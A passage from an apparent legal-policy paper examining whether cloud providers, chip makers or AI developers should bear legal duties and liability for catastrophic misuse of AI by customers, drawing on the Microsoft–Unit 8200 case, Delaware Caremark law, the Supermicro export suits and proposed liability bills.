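A victim could still argue that the provider's decision to keep an attacker's machines running is part of its "own operations". That argument would be strongest if the provider had received a credible warning, but a court might see it as a way around the limits on the provider's duties concerning customers. Britain has no comparable general law. Its Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large companies only to publish a yearly statement about slavery in their business and supply chains.

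### What Microsoft did about Unit 8200

In 2025 journalists accused a Microsoft customer of serious abuses, and Microsoft had to decide how to respond. The case shows how much a cloud provider can learn about misuse and whether any of these duties requires it to act.

Employees and campaigners had complained that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to harm civilians in Gaza. In May 2025, Microsoft said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

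On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The newspaper had investigated jointly with two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a new review.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had searched Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the customer's content. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. He acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things Microsoft could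 not find out without breaking its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's ordinary business records therefore helped only after someone had told the company what to look for. At least some of those records probably existed in May, when the first review found nothing wrong. This is evidence for a duty to investigate specific warnings, and should lower expectations of what a routine review would find.

No law in this section compelled Microsoft to act. The French law does not cover Microsoft's parent company. The EU directive did not yet apply to companies, and it would not have required Microsoft to examine what a cloud customer did. Smith cited Microsoft's principles and terms of service, and wrote that every company decides "what products and services to offer". The terms allowed Microsoft to stop providing services, but outsiders could not have enforced them. EU data protection law might have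 applied to recordings held in the Netherlands, though Smith did not mention it.

Under the UN principles, Microsoft was at least directly linked to the surveillance if the reports were accurate. If it had learned of the surveillance and changed nothing, it might have become a contributor. In October, Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) published a letter from several rights groups urging the company to also suspend other business that contributed to abuses.

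Withdrawing the services may not have ended the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 apparently moved the data within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The digital rights group EFF said neither Google nor Amazon had replied substantively to its questions about their human rights commitments. A customer can get around one provider's voluntary refusal much more easily than a legal duty that binds all providers.

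### What Delaware expects of directors

Many large American companies, including the server maker Supermicro, are incorporated in the state of Delaware, whose courts decide what their directors owe them. (Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State.) The leading case on oversight is *In re Caremark* (1996), about a health-care company that paid some $250 million after its employees allegedly gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors break their duty if they do either of these things:

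- They make no good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports important problems to the board.
- They set up such a system, but consciously fail to monitor it or ignore the warnings it produces.

Both require bad faith, which means the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do, but no company can excuse bad faith. Shareholders therefore rarely win these cases.

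*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first route somewhat easier. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes did not mention them.

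Blue Bell replied that it had followed government food safety rules and that managers reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought neither point showed that the directors themselves had tried to oversee safety. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream and let the case continue.

This creates a better incentive than negligence law, which can discourage companies from looking for risks. After *Marchand*, having no record of discussing a central danger exposes a board to liability. But directors who ignore a warning that reaches them are exposed through the second route.

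### Why SolarWinds' directors won

Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the update. Shareholders sued the directors after the attack became public in December 2020. They alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years beforehand, and that the company had used the password "solarwinds123".

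Cybersecurity is as central to a software company as food safety is to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Even so, a Delaware judge dismissed a shareholder suit against a software company's directors in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), and the state's Supreme Court upheld his decision. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one had received a briefing on it. The judge thought the committees reported poorly to the board, but he saw no bad faith. He also stressed that the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break any law.

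Delaware judges treat lawbreaking differently from business risk because directors have no right to break the law, even if it would be profitable. Investors want directors to take business risks, and a judge looking back after a disaster can easily call a reasonable gamble reckless. In 2009 a Delaware court used similar reasoning to protect Citigroup's directors from liability for the bank's losses on subprime mortgages.

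There is a good objection to applying this to catastrophic risk, which is that investors can agree to risk their money on a bold strategy, but people who die in a hospital attack never agreed to anything. *Marchand* also put a lot of weight on consumer safety. But food safety law governed Blue Bell, and aviation law governed Boeing, whose directors faced a similar claim after two fatal crashes. Nobody has tested whether directors must oversee a deadly risk that no statute or regulation covers. The SolarWinds judge left room for liability in an extreme case, so shareholders could try to bring such a claim.

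### Oversight at a chip or server company

*Caremark* applies best to laws like export controls, which are binding and central to the business of a company that sells AI chips or servers abroad. The company's directors should be able to show that someone on the board receives regular reports on export compliance, and that managers must pass on serious signs of smuggling. A board that had never asked how the company checks its resellers would be in a position like that of Blue Bell's board, but directors would probably not be liable if a working system failed to catch a clever smuggler.

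Suppose a chip maker's directors never discuss whether customers might use its chips to attack hospitals. No American law requires the company to find out, apart from a few rules on weapons and prohibited buyers. A court would probably treat the omission as a failure to oversee business risk and follow the SolarWinds ruling.

*Caremark* therefore gives directors a personal reason to take existing law seriously, but it creates few new duties for the company. If Congress or a state required cloud providers to check their largest customers, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, existing Delaware law would require directors to oversee those checks.

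### The shareholder suits against Supermicro

On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, senior executive and director of Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse him and two others of illegally sending servers with Nvidia chips to China. They say the men sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which bought $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, according to The Standard's *Super Micro sued by shareholders over China-related criminal case against co-founder, others*. Prosecutors charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) reported that Liaw left the board.

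Within a week an investor had sued Supermicro in California. Bloomberg Law's *Supermicro Investor Sues Over Affiliates’ AI Smuggling Charges* (2026) says the complaint accused the company of hiding its dependence on illegal sales to China and the weakness of its internal controls. In July a judge combined this suit with similar ones, and the investors filed a new complaint on 9 October.

In BLB&G's *City of Hialeah Employees’ Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc*, the investors' lawyers say Supermicro falsely claimed to follow all American export rules and go "above and beyond" them, and to get only about 1% of its revenue from China. Supermicro's shares fell 33% after the arrest. They fell another 28% in June, when the company disclosed subpoenas from the Securities and Exchange Commission and three federal prosecutors' offices, and 8% more after reports of a raid on its offices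 in Taiwan.

Morales (2026), in *Supermicro sued by shareholders*, reports a further allegation that a former chief growth officer must have known about the illicit sales. Supermicro's chief executive wrote in March that the company appeared to be the victim of schemes that had deceived both its compliance team and the federal authorities (Liang, 2026, *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*).

These are securities suits, in which investors say that false statements led them to pay too much for their shares and seek compensation for themselves. In a *Caremark* oversight case, by contrast, shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf, and any money normally goes to the company. The D&O Diary's *Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk* (2026) describes both kinds of suit over economic sanctions. Investors in the Kazakh company Kaspi.kz accused it of misleading them about whether its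 bank helped Russians evade sanctions, while a JPMorgan Chase shareholder sued on the bank's behalf.

Supermicro's directors already face a suit of the second kind, but it concerns the company's accounts. *Super Micro Hit With Stockholder Derivative Suit In Del* (Montgomery, 2025) reports that a shareholder sued over allegedly misleading financial reports and statements about internal controls. The company's auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in October 2024 and, according to BLB&G's *Super Micro Computer, Inc*, doubted that the board could act independently of the chief executive. In December 2024, Supermicro said a special committee had found no evidence of misconduct.

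Shareholders who brought an oversight claim over exports would cite the auditor's doubts and Liaw's seat on the board. But the auditor's doubts were about accounts, not smuggling, and a court would not automatically assume that the other directors knew what Liaw allegedly did. Supermicro also had a compliance team, so it would be hard to argue that the board had set up no oversight system at all. Shareholders would need evidence that the other directors saw signs of diversion and chose to ignore them.

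One advantage of securities suits for people worried about catastrophic risk is that they can make voluntary promises expensive to break. If Nvidia told investors that it was carrying out the September accord's commitments when it was not, investors who lost money could sue, even though the accord itself is unenforceable. But a company can reduce its risk of being sued by promising less.

### Who can enforce these duties?

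| Duty | Does it reach catastrophic misuse by customers? | To whom does the company or director owe it? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN principles and OECD guidelines | Yes | Nobody, as a matter of law | Anyone can complain to a National Contact Point |
| French duty of vigilance | Uncertain | People whom the company's activities or suppliers may harm | Anyone with a legitimate interest can seek an order; victims can seek compensation |
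| EU directive, from July 2029 | Mostly no | The state, and people whom the company's operations or suppliers may harm | National regulators; victims where national law allows |
| *Caremark* oversight | Mainly where the company's part in it would break the law | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Securities law | Only if the company misled investors about it | Investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission |

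The Boeing case illustrates the *Caremark* row. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders argued that the directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety. The parties settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid that money to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims.

The families in the hospital example also could not sue the cloud provider's directors under *Caremark*, however little the board had done. Shareholders could sue only if the company had suffered a loss, and it might not have lost anything if nobody traced the attack to its machines.

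## Should the duty fall on infrastructure companies or on AI developers?

AI developers know more than anyone about what their models can do, and they can change those models. A cloud provider knows much less, but it can cut off an attacker whom no court can reach. Two proposals from July 2026 would divide liability in nearly opposite ways. Porcaro suggests the company hosting an AI model might share liability with the model's user. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would hold developers liable and exempt most infrastructure companies.

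### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Suppose an AI developer could prevent an attack by spending $1 million on safeguards, while a cloud provider would have to spend $50 million inspecting its customers to prevent it. On this view, the developer should be liable. If the law held the provider liable instead, the provider might pay the developer to add the safeguards, but it would have nobody to pay if the attacker used an old copy of the model downloaded from the internet.

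Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts hold liable the party that was in the best position to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment. This leaves judges less to decide than Learned Hand's test, under which the court must itself work out whether the precaution was worth its cost.

With AI, the company that knows about a danger is often not the one that can stop it. In the hospital example, the provider could shut down the attacker's machines in seconds but may not know that it should. The developer may know that its model can break into hospital equipment, but it cannot stop someone who is running a downloaded copy.

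People who apply the idea to AI therefore disagree about the answer. Curl and Rozenshtein would place responsibility first on developers and the companies that deploy their models when a system fails unpredictably, and on the user when someone misuses it on purpose. A 2024 Cato Institute commentary argues that a brokerage using a general AI model is better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law, because it has its own compliance team. But a user who attacks a hospital may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay damages, in which case making that person liable would not protect anyone.

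Courts have sometimes held intermediaries liable instead. The law professor Catherine Sharkey describes rulings against online shopping platforms over products bought through them, on the ground that the platforms were better able to prevent the harm. That reasoning is weaker for a company that rents out chips, because it does not normally see the programs its customers run, whereas a shopping platform knows which products it lists and can read complaints about them.

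### When should a company police someone else's misconduct?

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should punish companies that could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. He had lawyers and accountants in mind. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions and applies his framework to internet companies. The table applies the conditions to chips and cloud services.

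| Condition | Cloud provider | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer | True of many foreign or anonymous attackers, less true of AI developers with money to lose | True of many smugglers and foreign buyers |
| The company has too little reason of its own to step in | Mostly true: it protects its own machines, but loses revenue if it drops a customer who harms strangers | Mostly true, apart from export law: a smuggled chip earns it as much as any other |
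| It can and will stop the misconduct reliably, wherever else the wrongdoer might go | It can stop a customer at once, but the customer can rent elsewhere | Buyers have few alternatives, but chips already sold keep working |
| The law can get it to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost | Cheap for the largest customers, hard for a small attack | Cheap for direct buyers, hard for anyone further down the chain |

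Reliability is the hardest condition to meet, though a law that bound every cloud provider would help.

The choice between infrastructure companies and developers also depends partly on whom regulators can deter. Regulators can fine a large American developer directly, so they have less need for its cloud provider to police it. They need the provider's help more against an attacker they cannot find. Even the largest possible fine, though, may not be enough to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

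Kraakman also distinguished three jobs a gatekeeper might do. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship and influences what it does. Export law already makes chip makers act as bouncers, with the buyer's location and ownership as the main test. A cloud provider can also be a whistleblower, but it rarely knows enough about a customer's work to be a chaperone. A developer that runs its own model for customers is best placed to be a chaperone, because every request passes through its systems.

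*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a whistleblowing plan that would require lawyers and similar advisers to report suspicious clients to a regulator, as banks report possible money laundering, but not to stop them. A cloud provider with only this duty could report the hospital attacker and keep the machines running while it waited for a reply. But the plan would leave existing liability in place, so the patients' families could still sue the provider for negligence.

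These conditions favour giving developers the main duty to assess what their models could do, and cloud providers a narrower duty to know their largest customers and act on credible warnings. Requiring chip makers to do much more than check their buyers and resellers is hard to justify.

### Why upstream rules are blunter

In a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules become less precise the further "upstream" in the supply chain they apply, meaning closer to the chip factory. The same chips can be used for medical research and weapons work, so a restriction on chips affects both.

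They still see advantages in acting at the chip stage. Only one customer can use a chip's full capacity at a time, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Officials can measure computing power and see some of the largest data centres in satellite images. There are also few companies to supervise.

Cloud providers are easier for American lawmakers to reach, because the largest are based in the United States. But monitoring customers could expose their trade secrets, such as training techniques. Officials could also abuse a power to cut off computing, for instance by using it against companies the governing party dislikes.

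Rules at both stages assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, so they become less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that export controls may even have sped this up by forcing the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find more efficient methods.

Rules for developers avoid some of these problems. Fixing a weakness in a model can protect the many applications built on it, and developers have expertise that governments lack. But nobody has a good definition of "safe enough", developers may tune their models to pass required tests, and they cannot control every later use.

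Curl and Rozenshtein suggest choosing a stage by how much context is needed to recognise the harm. Child sexual abuse material is harmful in any context, so upstream companies can act against it. A detailed discussion of virology might help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon, and a company closer to the user is more likely to know which.

They also recommend strengthening potential victims where possible. A hospital with good backups and up-to-date software is safer from every attacker, whoever supplied the attacker's chips. This is a sensible use of public money, but it can't replace other duties when there is no adequate defence, as with nuclear weapons.

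### Is hosting AI abnormally dangerous?

Porcaro relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which older cases call "ultrahazardous". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, strict liability applies to an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting qualifies because few people do it and debris can land in unexpected places even when the crew is careful.

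Plain hosting would probably fail both parts of the test. Cloud computing is in very common use, and almost all of it hurts nobody. The test also assumes that everyone, including the customer, is careful. A customer who deliberately attacks a hospital is committing a crime, so the attack doesn't show that hosting is dangerous when everyone is careful.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a railway car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. A cloud provider could likewise argue against strict liability by saying that negligence law already covers most of the precautions victims would accuse it of neglecting.

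Developing the most advanced models is a better candidate. Few companies do it, and Porcaro notes that developers themselves say some risk remains after every safeguard. A developer could reply that millions of people use these models, or that its precautions would have worked if everyone had followed them. The Hugging Face break-in is poor evidence that the danger is unavoidable, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and resumed its tests after a warning.

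Porcaro's main practical argument for strict liability is that judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care. He expects someone to try the argument soon, perhaps over a scam that used a cloud-hosted model.

He does not define "hosting provider". A company that runs a ready-made model for its customers can at least filter their requests, but if the term covers any company whose machines the model runs on, it would include providers that can't see the model. The host and the user would each be liable for the full amount, so victims would usually collect from whichever could pay, which in the hospital example would be the cloud provider.

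### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's bill would declare that developing, training and releasing frontier AI models is abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide the question. A developer would be strictly liable if its model significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or if, within 12 months, it caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers companies that have done a training run of more than about 10²⁶ operations and control a model capable of such harm. If one such company builds on another's model, victims could claim the full amount from either.

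A company that supplies generally available computing power would be exempt if it didn't direct or "materially shape" the model's design, training or release. The drafting is unclear about whether a provider that did would be liable. It would lose this exemption, but the same section limits liability under the Act to frontier AI developers, so a victim would probably have to show that the provider had effectively become a frontier AI developer, for example by directing the training run.

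If the hospital attacker rented 50 chips and ran a downloaded frontier model, Porcaro's approach might make the cloud provider pay. Under the bill, the developer would pay if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and occurred within five years of the model's release. If the model came from a company that had never done such a large training run, nobody would owe anything under the bill. The families could still sue the provider for negligence, because the exemption does not affect other laws.

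The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two reasons for concentrating on developers. Victims cannot see developers' internal design and safety decisions, and developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. The second is a good reason to protect a start-up but a weaker reason to exempt Amazon or Microsoft, which have far more bargaining power.

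Unlike the American rules for nuclear operators, the bill does not require developers to carry insurance. The exemption could therefore leave victims with a strict-liability claim against a bankrupt developer.

The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats AI models as products and counts a company that makes a model available to others by "hosting" it as a distributor. A distributor of a defective model could be liable for all of the harm if its own conduct was a legal cause of it. Neither bill is law, but if both were enacted, a cloud provider that offered another company's model to its customers might be liable under the companion bill and exempt under the other.

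Commentators also disagree about strict liability for developers. A LawAI commentary on California's SB 1047 supports it, arguing that companies do too much of a risky activity when other people bear the harm. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability ignores how much it would add to the cost of compensating victims through insurance.

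OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would instead limit lawsuits against AI developers over mass harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The limit would apply to developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. If a state protected developers this way but not their suppliers, victims would have more reason to sue the cloud provider.

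### What have bank checks achieved?

The Cato Institute opposes broad customer checks in the AI industry and cites American bank reporting rules as a warning. Banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, even by a customer they have known for decades. Cato says that in one year these rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, or roughly one for every 100,000 reports.

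These figures are evidence that indiscriminate reporting is expensive, but they probably understate the benefits because they leave out investigations by other agencies and any crimes that the checks deterred. Egan and Heim's proposed duty would also produce far fewer reports, because it would cover only the very largest computing customers. Cato's objection is stronger against the Commerce Department's proposal, which would cover every foreign customer, however small.

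The banking rules also show that a duty is hard to narrow later. In 1994, Congress ordered the Treasury to cut the number of cash reports by at least 30%. It complained about the volume again in 2001 and told the Treasury to reconsider the $10,000 threshold in 2020. Cato says these efforts failed. A threshold based on computing power would have a similar problem, because faster chips would bring more ordinary customers above it every year.

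Cato also doubts that checks would catch the right people. A security tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang could give an AI model the same instruction to map a network. The tester would describe the job honestly and the criminal would lie, so Cato expects checks to "filter for candor, more so than criminality". Cato would prefer to start with heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity.

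Heavier penalties are the least convincing of these alternatives. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters people much more than its severity. Customer checks can make punishment more certain, because the records they produce help investigators even when customers lied about their purpose. Cato itself accepts checks in some cases, such as when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

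### Privacy and searches for the government

Customer checks also create records that would be dangerous if stolen. Cato points out that companies' descriptions of their security work could reveal their clients' unfixed weaknesses, so a thief who stole these records from an AI developer would have a list of targets. A cloud provider that asked its customers the same questions would run the same risk. Providers could reduce it by collecting less and deleting records sooner, but they would then have less to give investigators.

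In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not generally apply to private companies. Cato notes that the bank-reporting law lets the Treasury designate a bank as an "agent of the United States Government", and fears that AI rules could also make developers government agents. If a court considered a cloud provider a government agent, the provider's searches would have to meet the amendment's standards. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests.

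A law ordering providers to inspect every customer's code would therefore invite a constitutional challenge. Federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids much of this problem, because providers must report the material they find but do not have to look for it. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to credible evidence of a planned attack. A duty to record customers' names and payments would be easier to defend than a duty to search their work, because the Supreme Court has generally given less protection to business records that customers share with a company.

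### Lawful customers and small providers

A provider that fears liability may turn away customers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a university laboratory would bring a provider $5,000 in profit, but the provider sees a one-in-a-million chance that the account will lead to a $10 billion disaster. Under strict liability, the provider's expected cost is $10,000, so it would refuse the laboratory even if the research could save many lives.

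The internet's history suggests this is a real danger. The digital rights group CDT (2012) found that the threat of liability leads online services to block even legal material. The law can also penalise companies for trying to help. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a customer's allegedly defamatory message because it screened its message boards. CompuServe had won a similar case in 1991, after a judge wrongly accepted that it could not screen what customers uploaded. Congress later replaced the Prodigy rule with Section 230.

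A duty based on fault would reduce both problems. A provider that acted reasonably on a credible warning would owe nothing, so it would have less reason to reject the university. The law would also need to give customers a quick way to appeal, because a competitor could make a false report.

Small companies would find any of these duties harder to afford. Cato predicts that enforcers would avoid difficult foreign cases and concentrate on start-ups, which would help the largest companies keep their lead. Exempting small providers would be risky, because an attacker could choose one. It would be safer to require the most expensive checks only for customers who rent a very large amount of computing power, since even a small provider earns enough from such a customer to pay for them.

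### Moving out of reach

Curl and Rozenshtein warn that strict rules for cloud providers could drive developers to other countries and encourage governments to build their own cloud industries. This is less of a problem for the largest training runs, because few places have enough chips and the November export rule already applies to American chips in many foreign data centres. A customer who needs only 50 chips can move much more easily.

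Some customers could avoid cloud companies by running a downloaded model on their own hardware. Zittrain describes a similar change in music piracy. The Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but newer networks often had no central company to sue or shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to respond by asking software makers for ways to disable programs that people had already installed. Proposals to build licences or location checks into AI chips would similarly put controls in the product itself.

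### Cloud companies that also build or fund models

Choosing between developers and infrastructure companies is harder when one company is both, as Google is. Curl and Rozenshtein would regulate each role separately, whoever performs it.

That makes it clear which rules apply, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If the law made Google check its cloud customers, Google could learn how much computing power a rival developer was using and perhaps what it was training. It would also have a legal reason to cut that rival off. One safeguard would be to send sensitive information straight to a regulator and have the regulator approve any shutdown that wasn't urgent.

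Cloud providers' investments in AI developers create the opposite temptation, to let a dangerous training run continue. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that stopped a run by one of these developers could lower the value of its own investment.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, Google would be liable for a catastrophe caused by its own Gemini model. But if an Anthropic model running on Google's machines caused the harm, Google would be exempt unless it had day-to-day control over Anthropic's AI development or had otherwise helped to develop the model. The bill treats Google like an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic, even though Google can switch off the machines running Anthropic's model and most shareholders cannot.

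### Making AI companies share the cost

Another proposal, from Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, is that if a frontier AI company caused more damage than it could pay for, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. Friedman calls this "shared residual liability" and models it on the state associations through which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a failed competitor.

Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage but can pay only $20 billion. If its three competitors accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of their combined risk, they would owe $40 billion, $24 billion and $16 billion. Friedman hopes that the prospect of paying would lead companies to monitor one another and share safety techniques. He also thinks it would weaken the pressure to cut corners to release a model first.

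Much would depend on how the law measured each company's risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue, similar to the one the American deposit insurer uses for banks. Those two factors measure size better than care, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one. Companies would also need access to their competitors' laboratories to monitor each other properly. Some disasters would cost more than the whole group could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

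His proposal covers frontier AI companies, so Google would presumably be included as a developer. Lawmakers could add companies that mainly supply infrastructure, which would provide more money for victims. The case is stronger for cloud providers than for chip makers, because a cloud provider could reduce its share of the risk by cutting off a dangerous developer. But adding cloud providers would give them a financial reason to refuse small or unfamiliar developers, and would give providers that have their own models another excuse to turn away competitors.
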